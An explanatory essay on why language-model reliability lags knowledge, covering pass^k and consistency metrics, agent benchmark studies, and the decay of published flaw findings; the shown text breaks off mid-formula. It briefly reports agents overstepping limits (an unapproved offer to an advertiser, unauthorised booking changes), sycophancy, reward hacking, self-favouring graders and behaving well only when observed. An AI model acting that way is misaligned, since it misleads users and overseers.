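# Why the reliability of large language models has lagged behind their knowledge and fluency

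## What does it mean for a language model to be reliable?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing to produce text piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. So do AI agents, which add software that gives the model tools (a browser, a database, an email account) and lets it work through a task over many steps. The leading models have broad knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, reports that by early 2026 they scored over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They also write fluently in many languages. But they still make false statements and give inconsistent answers to identical questions, according to the same survey.

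Reliability covers whether a model's statements are true, whether it does as well on the tenth attempt as on the first, whether it follows its instructions, and whether it pursues what people want from it. Knowledge and fluency don't guarantee any of these. For example, a model can write a well-written paragraph about a court case that never took place, and readers can't detect the error from the prose alone.

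### Two stages of training

Developers build a model in two main stages. During pretraining, a program takes a passage from the collection, has the model predict the next small piece of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the correct piece becomes more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), pretraining maximises, on average over the collection,

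$$\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the piece of text at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that piece. Prediction of this kind needs facts. Nobody can dependably supply the word after "the capital of Mongolia is" without knowing the answer, and a model that also gets the following words right has picked up grammar and style. So knowledge and fluency come out of pretraining as by-products. But no term in the sum asks whether the text is true, or whether it is what a user wanted.

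The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes as "knowledge without behavior". When given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests with good answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of output that earn high scores more likely. The score reflects human raters' preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a program checks the output, for instance by running the model's code against tests. Post-training mainly shapes the model's behaviour, meaning how it answers, what it refuses and when it stops.

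There is some direct evidence for this division of labour inside the models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that factual knowledge stayed in the same locations, though post-training adapted it and added some new representations. The internal pattern associated with true statements was also nearly the same before and after post-training. The pattern associated with refusing a request was different, as one would expect if refusal comes from post-training.

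The division is only approximate, though. Training with verifiable rewards improves skill in mathematics and programming as well as behaviour, and text like that used in pretraining can shape behaviour too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on its Alignment Science Blog that extra training on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and on documents about the principles the company sets for Claude, improved the model's alignment. These texts resembled ordinary pretraining documents and did not demonstrate how to answer a user, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning.

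Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, drew an early contrast between knowledge and behaviour in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They argued that making a language model bigger does not in itself make it better at doing what its user intends, because predicting the next word of a web page and following an instruction helpfully are different objectives. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs, and used this work to post-train GPT-3, then a leading model, into a set of models called InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with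 41% for GPT-3.

The InstructGPT models were generally more truthful than GPT-3 on a test built around common misconceptions. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a plain GPT-3 of the same size, even though people preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training a model to give answers people prefer did not always make it more truthful.

Ouyang and colleagues compared models that had post-training with models that had none. Their result shows that scale alone did not make models obedient or truthful, and that a comparatively cheap second stage of training helped. But the leading chatbots of 2026 have all had extensive post-training, and the result leaves open whether reliability still lags after years of it.

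### Six properties that come apart

A language model is truthful to the extent that what it says is true, and honest to the extent that what it says matches what it represents as true. *Truthful AI* (2021) explains that checking truthfulness means comparing the model's statements with the world, while checking honesty means comparing them with the model's beliefs. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but wrong. If the same model says "Canberra" to mislead a user, it is dishonest, even though its answer happens to be true.

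Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, and researchers mostly use a working definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided it answers related questions consistently. A lie is then a statement that differs from that belief and is intended to be accepted as true. A hallucination, which is a plausible falsehood stated as if it were known fact, need not be a lie.

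*Truthful AI* favours truthfulness over honesty as a goal for developers, partly because checking it requires no theory of machine belief. Another reason is that a system rewarded for a convenient falsehood, but tested only for honesty, can pass by coming to believe the falsehood. Ren and colleagues warn that scores on truthfulness tests rise as models learn more facts, so a high score may show only that a model is well informed, not how it would behave under pressure. Because the two measures have different weaknesses, a developer who tracks only one can miss a decline in the other.

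A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers test this by grouping answers by confidence and checking, for example, that about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. A model that is right on 60% of history questions and attaches "60% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 40% that are wrong. When confidence does separate right answers from wrong ones, the developer can have the model abstain by replying "I don't know" whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold.

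Consistency means giving results of the same quality when someone repeats or rewords a task. A shop's chatbot that gives every customer the same wrong deadline for returns is consistent but untruthful.

Controllability is how dependably a model follows instructions and stays within the limits set for it. Since several parties give instructions, the definition needs an order of precedence. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* calls this a chain of command, which includes the company's published rules for model behaviour and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on the model, and from users. A chatbot that follows a shop's instruction to tell customers that a discontinued kettle is in stock is obedient but untruthful. Developers sometimes rule out such obedience. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave,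 bars businesses from having it give users false information that could deceive them. It does allow role-play and persuasive essays on request, because both sides know the words are not sincere claims. So a model cannot score perfectly on every property at once, and a refusal that counts against controllability may count in favour of honesty.

Alignment is how far a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. An aligned assistant can still book the wrong train because it misread the timetable, which is a failure of truthfulness. A model that obeys every instruction when observed but cuts corners otherwise would pass any ordinary test of controllability without being aligned. Some alignment failures look like success from outside, such as sycophancy (sacrificing accuracy to flatter the user) and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the work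 the score is meant to measure).

What counts as reliable also depends on whose intentions the model should follow. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Of the six, consistency has the most developed mathematics. A language model normally picks each piece of text partly at random from the probable ones, so two runs of the same task can end differently. The average success rate over single attempts hides this variation, but two other measures show it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a good attempt. Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. *τ-bench*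 (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for a simulated customer-service desk, where an agent has to rebook flights or process returns under a written policy. The agent gets one attempt per customer and should treat customers with the same request the same way.

If an agent runs a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

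and the score is the average over all tasks. The second formula counts the ways to pick $k$ runs from the successes alone and divides by the ways to pick $k$ runs from all of them. With four successes in five runs, for example, pass@3 is 1, since any three runs must include a success, while pass^3 is 4/10.

Suppose two models each succeed on 80% of attempts. The steady model always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the erratic model has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If the erratic model attempts a task five times, it has a $0.8^5$, or about 33%, chance of succeeding every time and a $1 - 0.2^5$, or about 99.97%, chance of succeeding at least once.

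| | Single attempt | At least once in five (pass@5) | Every time in five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic model | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

A model that knows less can be more reliable than one that can do every kind of task but fails unpredictably. If the less knowledgeable model consistently fails at the same fifth of its work, users can learn not to give it that work. Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, treats this kind of predictability as central to reliability. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183 so regularly that nobody relied on them for arithmetic. Later models appeared able to add 50-digit numbers, so people began to rely on them, but the models could still get 3913 + 92 wrong.

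*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency differently, as $(2p-1)^2$ averaged over tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on a task. The steady model scores 1 and the erratic one 0.36. A model that failed at everything would also score 1, because this measure is high whenever outcomes repeat, while pass^k is high only when successes repeat. The difference matters when comparing results from different groups.

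Real agents fall between the two imaginary models. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday work in a simulated organisation. The best agent, Astra 6.2 max, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. If it had had a 68.2% chance of solving each task, those figures would have been about 97% and 32%, so some tasks were plainly harder for it than others. Chance still mattered a good deal, since it solved 32 of the tasks on some runs and failed them on others. In half of those 32, a failing run did something the task required the agent not to do, such as making an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. Much of the inconsistency here was therefore a failure of controllability that occurred on only some runs.

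Success on every run can overstate an agent's reliability when there are only a few runs. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will succeed three times in a row about half the time, so it would presumably fail some of the 50.0% of tasks it solved every time if it were given more runs. A large gap between single-attempt success and pass@k shows that the model can produce solutions it does not produce dependably. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against reading that gap as the improvement that more training would bring, since pass@k describes the current model and neither predicts nor limits what training could achieve.

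### Reliable for whom?

Engineers use "reliability" in an older and narrower sense. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies the definition from traditional software, under which reliability is the probability that a system will provide the required service without failure, during future use, under stated conditions. On this view, reliability is separate from safety, which means freedom from intolerable harm, and from security against attackers.

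The definition makes reliability depend on the user as well as the program. Zhao's central tool is the operational profile, a list of the demands a user makes with the frequency of each. For a system that answers separate demands, the probability of failure is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,F(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is how often demand $x$ occurs and $F(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if not. (With a language model, whose output varies, $F(x)$ becomes a probability.) The same model can therefore be reliable for one person and unreliable for another. Zhao gives the case of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was nine parts the first kind to one part the second would see it succeed about 87% of the time; reverse the proportions and the figure falls to 59%.

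For the same reason, the number of faults in a system is a poor measure of its reliability. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Many public benchmarks consist of deliberately hard cases, which are good for finding faults but not for estimating how often a given user will see failures. The failure rate on such a benchmark could be far higher than the user's, or lower if the user's work is more unusual than the benchmark.

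Evaluators also have to define failure before they measure reliability. For a billing service, "I can't answer that, let me pass you to a colleague" may be a success or a failure depending on what the company promised its customers, and the model's reliability depends on which it counts as.

### Two meanings of lag

Saying that reliability lags behind knowledge can mean that it is lower or that it improves more slowly, and the two claims need different evidence. For example, a model might answer 90% of exam questions correctly and succeed on every attempt at 50% of office tasks, while its successor manages 94% and 65%. Reliability is still lower than knowledge, but it has improved faster. Rabanser and colleagues use "lag" in the second sense, comparing gains in reliability with gains in accuracy over successive model releases.

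Both readings can mislead. On any given set of tasks, pass^k cannot exceed the single-attempt success rate, so its lower level follows from the definition and only the size of the gap is informative. The speed of improvement in pass^k depends on where a model starts. For a model with the same chance of success on every task, an improvement from 50% to 60% on single attempts raises pass^5 from 3% to 8%, while an improvement from 80% to 90% raises it from 33% to 59%. Knowledge tests close to their ceiling distort the comparison in the other direction, because a model at 95% has only five points left to gain and reliability will seem to catch up whatever happens. Rabanser and colleagues try to avoid the problem with measures meant to be independent of accuracy. Their score for robustness to rewording, for instance, divides a model's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals,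 so a weak model whose accuracy holds steady can outscore a strong one whose accuracy drops.

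## Has reliability improved more slowly than knowledge and skill?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* measures general capability by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so readers can compare models of different ages. Epoch AI reported in "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record score of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied it. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

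A model with a high overall score can still be weaker in some areas than others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index earlier in the year with 166, but scored 170 on mathematics and only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for employees. But a model can fall short of that standard through lack of skill as well as unreliability, and one round of tests doesn't give a rate of improvement. Finding that rate requires measuring reliability in the same way on old and new models.

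### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues did so for agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, consists of 165 assistant tasks that need web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service desk. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because another group had found errors in the other 24.

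Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded each instruction in five ways, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data it received. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. A separate language model checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or an unauthorised booking change.

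Rabanser and colleagues calculated twelve metrics in four groups from these runs. Their definition of "reliability" is narrower than truthfulness, consistency, controllability and alignment together, because it leaves out alignment with human values and resistance to attackers. They use "safety" to mean only that an agent keeps to its rules and does little damage when it breaks them.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Newer models against older ones |
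|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, and cost across identical runs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy with failing tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions, each relative to accuracy in normal conditions | Modest improvement on rewording; most models already near the maximum on tools and formats |
| Predictability | Calibration; whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures; the Brier score, which combines the two | Calibration clearly better; separation of successes from failures better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
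| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity of the violations that occur | Markedly fewer violations, most of low or moderate severity |

Outcome consistency, the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, is the metric closest to the everyday complaint that an agent succeeds one day and fails the next. The square comes from a variance. A success-or-failure outcome with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. If $p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeeded, the score over $T$ tasks is therefore

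$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t} p_t\,(1-p_t).$$

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five end the same way, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. This calculation corrects a mistake that readers found in an earlier preprint, so consistency figures that other writers took from the preprint may not match the published ones.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose only a little while accuracy rose a lot. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in τ-bench's structured service-desk tasks than in GAIA's open-ended ones, though they say the difficulty of the benchmarks may also have contributed.

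Outcome consistency remained low across all the models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. They handled tool timeouts well, but many did worse when a customer phrased the same request differently, even though a broken tool seems like the harder problem.

Agents' calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA their confidence did not get noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the most recent models it got worse. The researchers measured this separation by taking every pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. A company needs this separation if it wants to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

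### How much of the lag comes from the score?

The headline score is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average would hide rare but severe failures. This is sensible, but it also excludes one of the clearest improvements. Robustness to failing tools and robustness to altered formats each make up a ninth of the score, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so two ninths of the score had little room to rise. Another two ninths depend on whether an agent takes the same steps and costs the same each time, which may matter a good deal to an auditor or an accountant but won't matter to a passenger who wants a refund.

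If an agent's overall success rate is $a$, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0.64 for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, zero at 50%, and 0.64 again at 90%. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency, estimated from many runs, falls from 0.64 to zero, even though its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 0.001% to 3%. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggested that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so they vary more. The way the metric is calculated may also be part of the explanation.

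The settings may also have biased the comparison. The researchers set "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses each piece of text, to zero where they could. They could not do this for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, so those models ran on their makers' default settings. Reasoning models became common only during the period under study, so some of the newer agents probably ran with more randomness than the older ones, which could have made them look less reliable. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, though by a smaller margin than in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues note that a temperature of zero may instead make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use, where some randomness can improve accuracy.

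Errors in the benchmarks explain only part of the measured unreliability. Calibration looked much better on the 26 sound τ-bench airline tasks than on the full set. An agent that solves a task correctly and says it is confident will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. But removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency.

The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one version of the surrounding software for each, and relies on a language model to judge violations. Given all these limits, the evidence for a general lag is weaker than the headline result suggests, but it holds up fairly well for two particular abilities. Agents had room to become much better at repeating their successes and, on open-ended tasks, at recognising their failures, yet they improved little at either during two years of rapid progress in accuracy.

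### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can differ in reliability, with one steady and the other erratic. A model can also be accurate on a benchmark and lose much of that accuracy when someone rewords the questions. The objection that reliability is only capability under another name does hold for a perfect model, which is consistent because it always succeeds and can be certain of every answer without being overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in an appendix but consider it almost irrelevant to real models, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

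The reply is right about models with mid-range accuracy. If an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts overall, its rate of succeeding five times out of five on a task can be anywhere from 8% to 60%, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks.

This argument is less convincing for work that stays the same. Researchers write harder tests as models improve, but an airline's refund policy does not become harder. If an agent succeeds in 99% of its attempts at such work, it must succeed five times out of five on at least 95% of tasks, however its failures are spread, because the chance of at least one failure in five attempts cannot exceed five times 1%. Capability at that level does bring consistency, but not robustness, because the 99% applies only to the wordings and conditions in the test. It also doesn't ensure that the agent will notice when it fails. The objection therefore holds for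 routine tasks that an agent has nearly mastered and whose conditions are stable, but not for most of the work on which people are now trying out agents.

### Old findings about old models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presented evidence that reliability had declined. It compared successive models in three families, the newest model being GPT-4, and sorted their answers into correct, wrong and avoidant. The early models often avoided a question, for instance by replying with something irrelevant. The larger and more heavily tuned models did so much less. They were right more often, but they also gave wrong answers in many cases where earlier models had avoided the question, and a reader could easily take those answers for right ones.

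This result comes from older models. The newest models in the study by Rabanser and colleagues are clearly better calibrated than their predecessors, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that larger, more heavily tuned models are less reliable. However, the study did not repeat the 2024 tests, and a model can be well calibrated on agent tasks but still rarely leave a question unanswered.

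Much of the published evidence also concerns old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. The share of such publications that tested models at least a year old rose from 16% in 2023 to 69% in 2026. Most papers that report unreliable models are therefore about models that have newer successors.

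Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to the size of each effect and used it to estimate the effect's strength in September 2026, on a scale where 1 means as strong as in the original paper and 0 means gone. They counted a finding as expired once its trend had fallen to 0.2 or below.

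| Verdict | Findings | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Mostly failures of skill: counting letters, arithmetic in unusual number bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts. Also inventing references, giving up correct answers when challenged, leaking private details from meeting summaries, and answering less often in Arabic than in English |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Learning that A is B without learning that B is A, questions that need two facts in succession, instructions spread over several turns, errors in niche subjects, invented names of software packages, social biases, and vulnerability to users or hidden text that try to override a model's rules |
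| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models that grade answers favour their own, praise follows what the user seems to prefer, and "random" numbers come out unevenly |

Invented references are the most striking case. A 2023 study asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, though some models still did. Turner's commentary on the work, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), describes the leading models' rate of invented references as at or close to zero.

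Some flaws lasted far longer than others. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian press article on the study, that the effects that disappeared had lasted about 16 months on average. Overlong reasoning about simple sums vanished within six weeks after it was first described, while a stereotyped portrayal of Black women as "resilient" persisted for more than three years. About 60% of the flaws were still noticeable two years after publication.

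The counts by subject show no sign that dishonest or flattering behaviour as a whole has faded more slowly than bad reasoning, although one form of flattery has grown stronger. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception, which is nearly the same proportion. These are too few findings to settle much. The table at first seems to support the idea of a lag because its top row contains mostly failures of skill and its lower rows mostly matters of judgement.

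The 44% figure probably overstates the models' improvement somewhat, because developers are most likely to know about widely cited flaws and train against them. Almost everyone who builds language models must know the question of how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", for example. A model that no longer fails on famous examples may still have plenty of flaws that nobody has written a paper about. The trend also covers all 20 models together, so a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some of them.

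### Newer models on tasks within their reach

Other contrary evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models use up to tens of millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), far more than usual. To find where the gains of newer generations came from, they separated improvements in reach from improvements in reliability, which an average score combines. They define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within the model's reach.

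They estimated how both shares changed with model generation, adjusting for task difficulty. They tested six models from May 2025 to March 2026 in their main experiment and ten from about the same period on the cybersecurity challenges.

| Benchmark | Effect of model generation on reach | Effect on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | +0.488 | +0.218 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | +0.248 | +0.146 |
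| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.035 | +0.102 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | +0.631 | +0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +0.188 | +0.223 |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | +0.097 | +0.009 |

Newer models were more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Few other studies compare learning to do new things with learning to do them reliably as directly as this one, because both columns are shares of a whole. Reliability improved more than reach on two benchmarks, about as much on FrontierMath, and less on the other three. The sizes of these differences are rough because they depend on how the statistical model treats generation and difficulty, each model's reliability covers only the tasks it could solve, and FrontierMath contributed just 12 tasks. Still, if reliability generally improved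 more slowly than reach, the results should show it more clearly.

The test was lenient because a model could submit up to 999 answers in a single run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs of the main experiment and all the cybersecurity runs, the model also learned whether it had succeeded, which is feedback that most people who use an agent cannot give. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and did not fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro. The results therefore show that newer models find a solution in more of their runs, but they don't establish that the models give the user the right one.

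This study and the one by Rabanser and colleagues can both be correct despite their apparent disagreement, because they measure different things. If an old model solves a task in two runs out of five and a new model solves it in three, reliability as McFadyen and colleagues define it has risen from 40% to 60%. Outcome consistency is 0.04 for both models, because a split of two to three is as uneven as a split of three to two. A higher success rate noticeably raises consistency only once a model succeeds in well over half of its runs, and models have not reached that point on many of the hard tasks in current benchmarks.

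### Points and ratios

Even with perfect data, it would be difficult to say which of two abilities had improved faster, because they are measured on different scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, while the overall score of Rabanser and colleagues runs from 0 to 1. Nobody can say how much the second would have had to rise to keep pace with the first.

Gains in percentage scores can be hard to compare because the scores stop at 100. A model that goes from 98% to 99% gains one point and halves its errors, while a model that goes from 50% to 60% gains ten points but removes only a fifth of its errors. Either could count as the faster improvement, depending on whether we measure points gained or the share of errors removed.

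The choice matters because it can reverse the conclusion about whether reliability has lagged. The rows below compare how often a model succeeds on a single attempt with how often it succeeds on all of five attempts, again assuming the same chance of success on every task. Only that chance changes in each row.

| Success on one attempt | Success on all five | Points gained (one attempt / all five) | Failures divided by (one attempt / all five) |
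|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 60% | 3.1% → 7.8% | 10 / 4.7 | 1.25 / 1.05 |
| 80% → 90% | 32.8% → 59.0% | 10 / 26.3 | 2.00 / 1.64 |
| 98% → 99% | 90.4% → 95.1% | 1 / 4.7 | 2.00 / 1.96 |

When capability rises from 80% to 90%, reliability gains more than twice as many percentage points, but its failure rate falls by a smaller proportion. Whether reliability lagged in this range therefore depends on the measure. From 50% to 60%, reliability lags on both measures. Near 100%, the two failure rates fall by almost the same proportion, while reliability gains more percentage points.

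The gain in percentage points shows how many failures an improvement prevents. Over 10,000 tasks, going from 80% to 90% reliability prevents 1,000 failures, and going from 98% to 99% prevents 100. The ratio of failure rates shows how much longer an agent runs between failures. At 98% it fails on average once in 50 tasks, and at 99% once in 100. The time between failures matters more to a manager deciding whether someone still has to check every result.

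The studies disagree partly because they measure progress differently. Queen and Zou use the ratio between a flaw's old and new rates. A flaw that once affected 5% of answers and now affects 1% counts as expired under their rule, although the share of sound answers has risen only from 95% to 99%. Rabanser and colleagues chart overall reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where the same progress would look like a nearly flat line.

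Some results don't depend on the scale. Invented references fell from 55% to almost none, which is a large improvement in percentage points and a larger one as a ratio. This is evidence against the claim that reliability in general has not improved. The agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures on GAIA has barely improved on any scale.

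## Why does a model that can do a task not do it every time?

When a model fails a hard task, it may lack the skill. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used easy tasks instead. Its benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 short questions of a kind that most people can answer in about a minute. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without tools.

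### Easy questions, many attempts

The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The answer may change too, but the skill and the difficulty stay the same. Every model answered every question six times. The family score estimates the chance that four runs on each of the four questions, 16 runs in all, would all be correct. If a model answers question $j$ correctly in $c_j$ of its six runs, its score for the family is

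$$\text{family pass\^{}}4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

This is a severe test. One wrong answer in a family's 24 runs lowers the score from 1 to 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs avoid the wrong one.

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right on 69% of single attempts and had a family score of 18.6%. Yet every model was almost certain to get at least one of the 16 runs right.

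Chance alone would also produce a drop, but a larger one than was measured. If every run succeeded independently with the same probability $p$, the chance of 16 successes would be $p^{16}$, which averages about 60% for the top five models. The table compares this prediction with the measured scores. It also gives a second prediction, which uses each model's measured chance of getting four runs right on one question and assumes only that the four questions in a family are independent of one another.

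| Model | Right on one attempt | All 16 right, if all runs were independent | All 16 right, if the four questions were independent | All 16 right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70.1% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 64.5% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59.4% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59.4% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 48.7% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

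Failures cluster on individual questions. A model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, but this is only weak evidence that it will fail closely related questions. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four related questions, it usually failed on only one of them. Different models also tended to fail the same one. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, and there were few failures on the other three.

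A model that lacked the skill altogether would fail every question in the family. A detail of the particular question, such as one object partly hiding another, seems to cause the failure. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

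About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. People found the visual questions easiest. Letting a model reason for longer helped a great deal with text and symbols but hardly at all with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions and from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. There were also 132 labelled cases in which a model, usually a small one, slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, it worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different answer.

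These scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday easy questions. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they filtered the variants in a similar way with two more models. Since models tend to fail the same questions, this presumably lowered newer models' scores too. It may also have affected the ranking, because three of the seven filtering models were from Google, three were from Anthropic and only one was from OpenAI, whose models took the top two places.

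The researchers also dropped any original question that fewer than three of four people solved, which favours humans in the comparison. Even so, people working without a calculator or other aids got 90.8% of the remaining originals right, less than the top models got on a single attempt. The researchers did not test people with the repeated runs and variants used to calculate a family score.

### Four sources of variation

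The most familiar source of variation is deliberate. At each step a model computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

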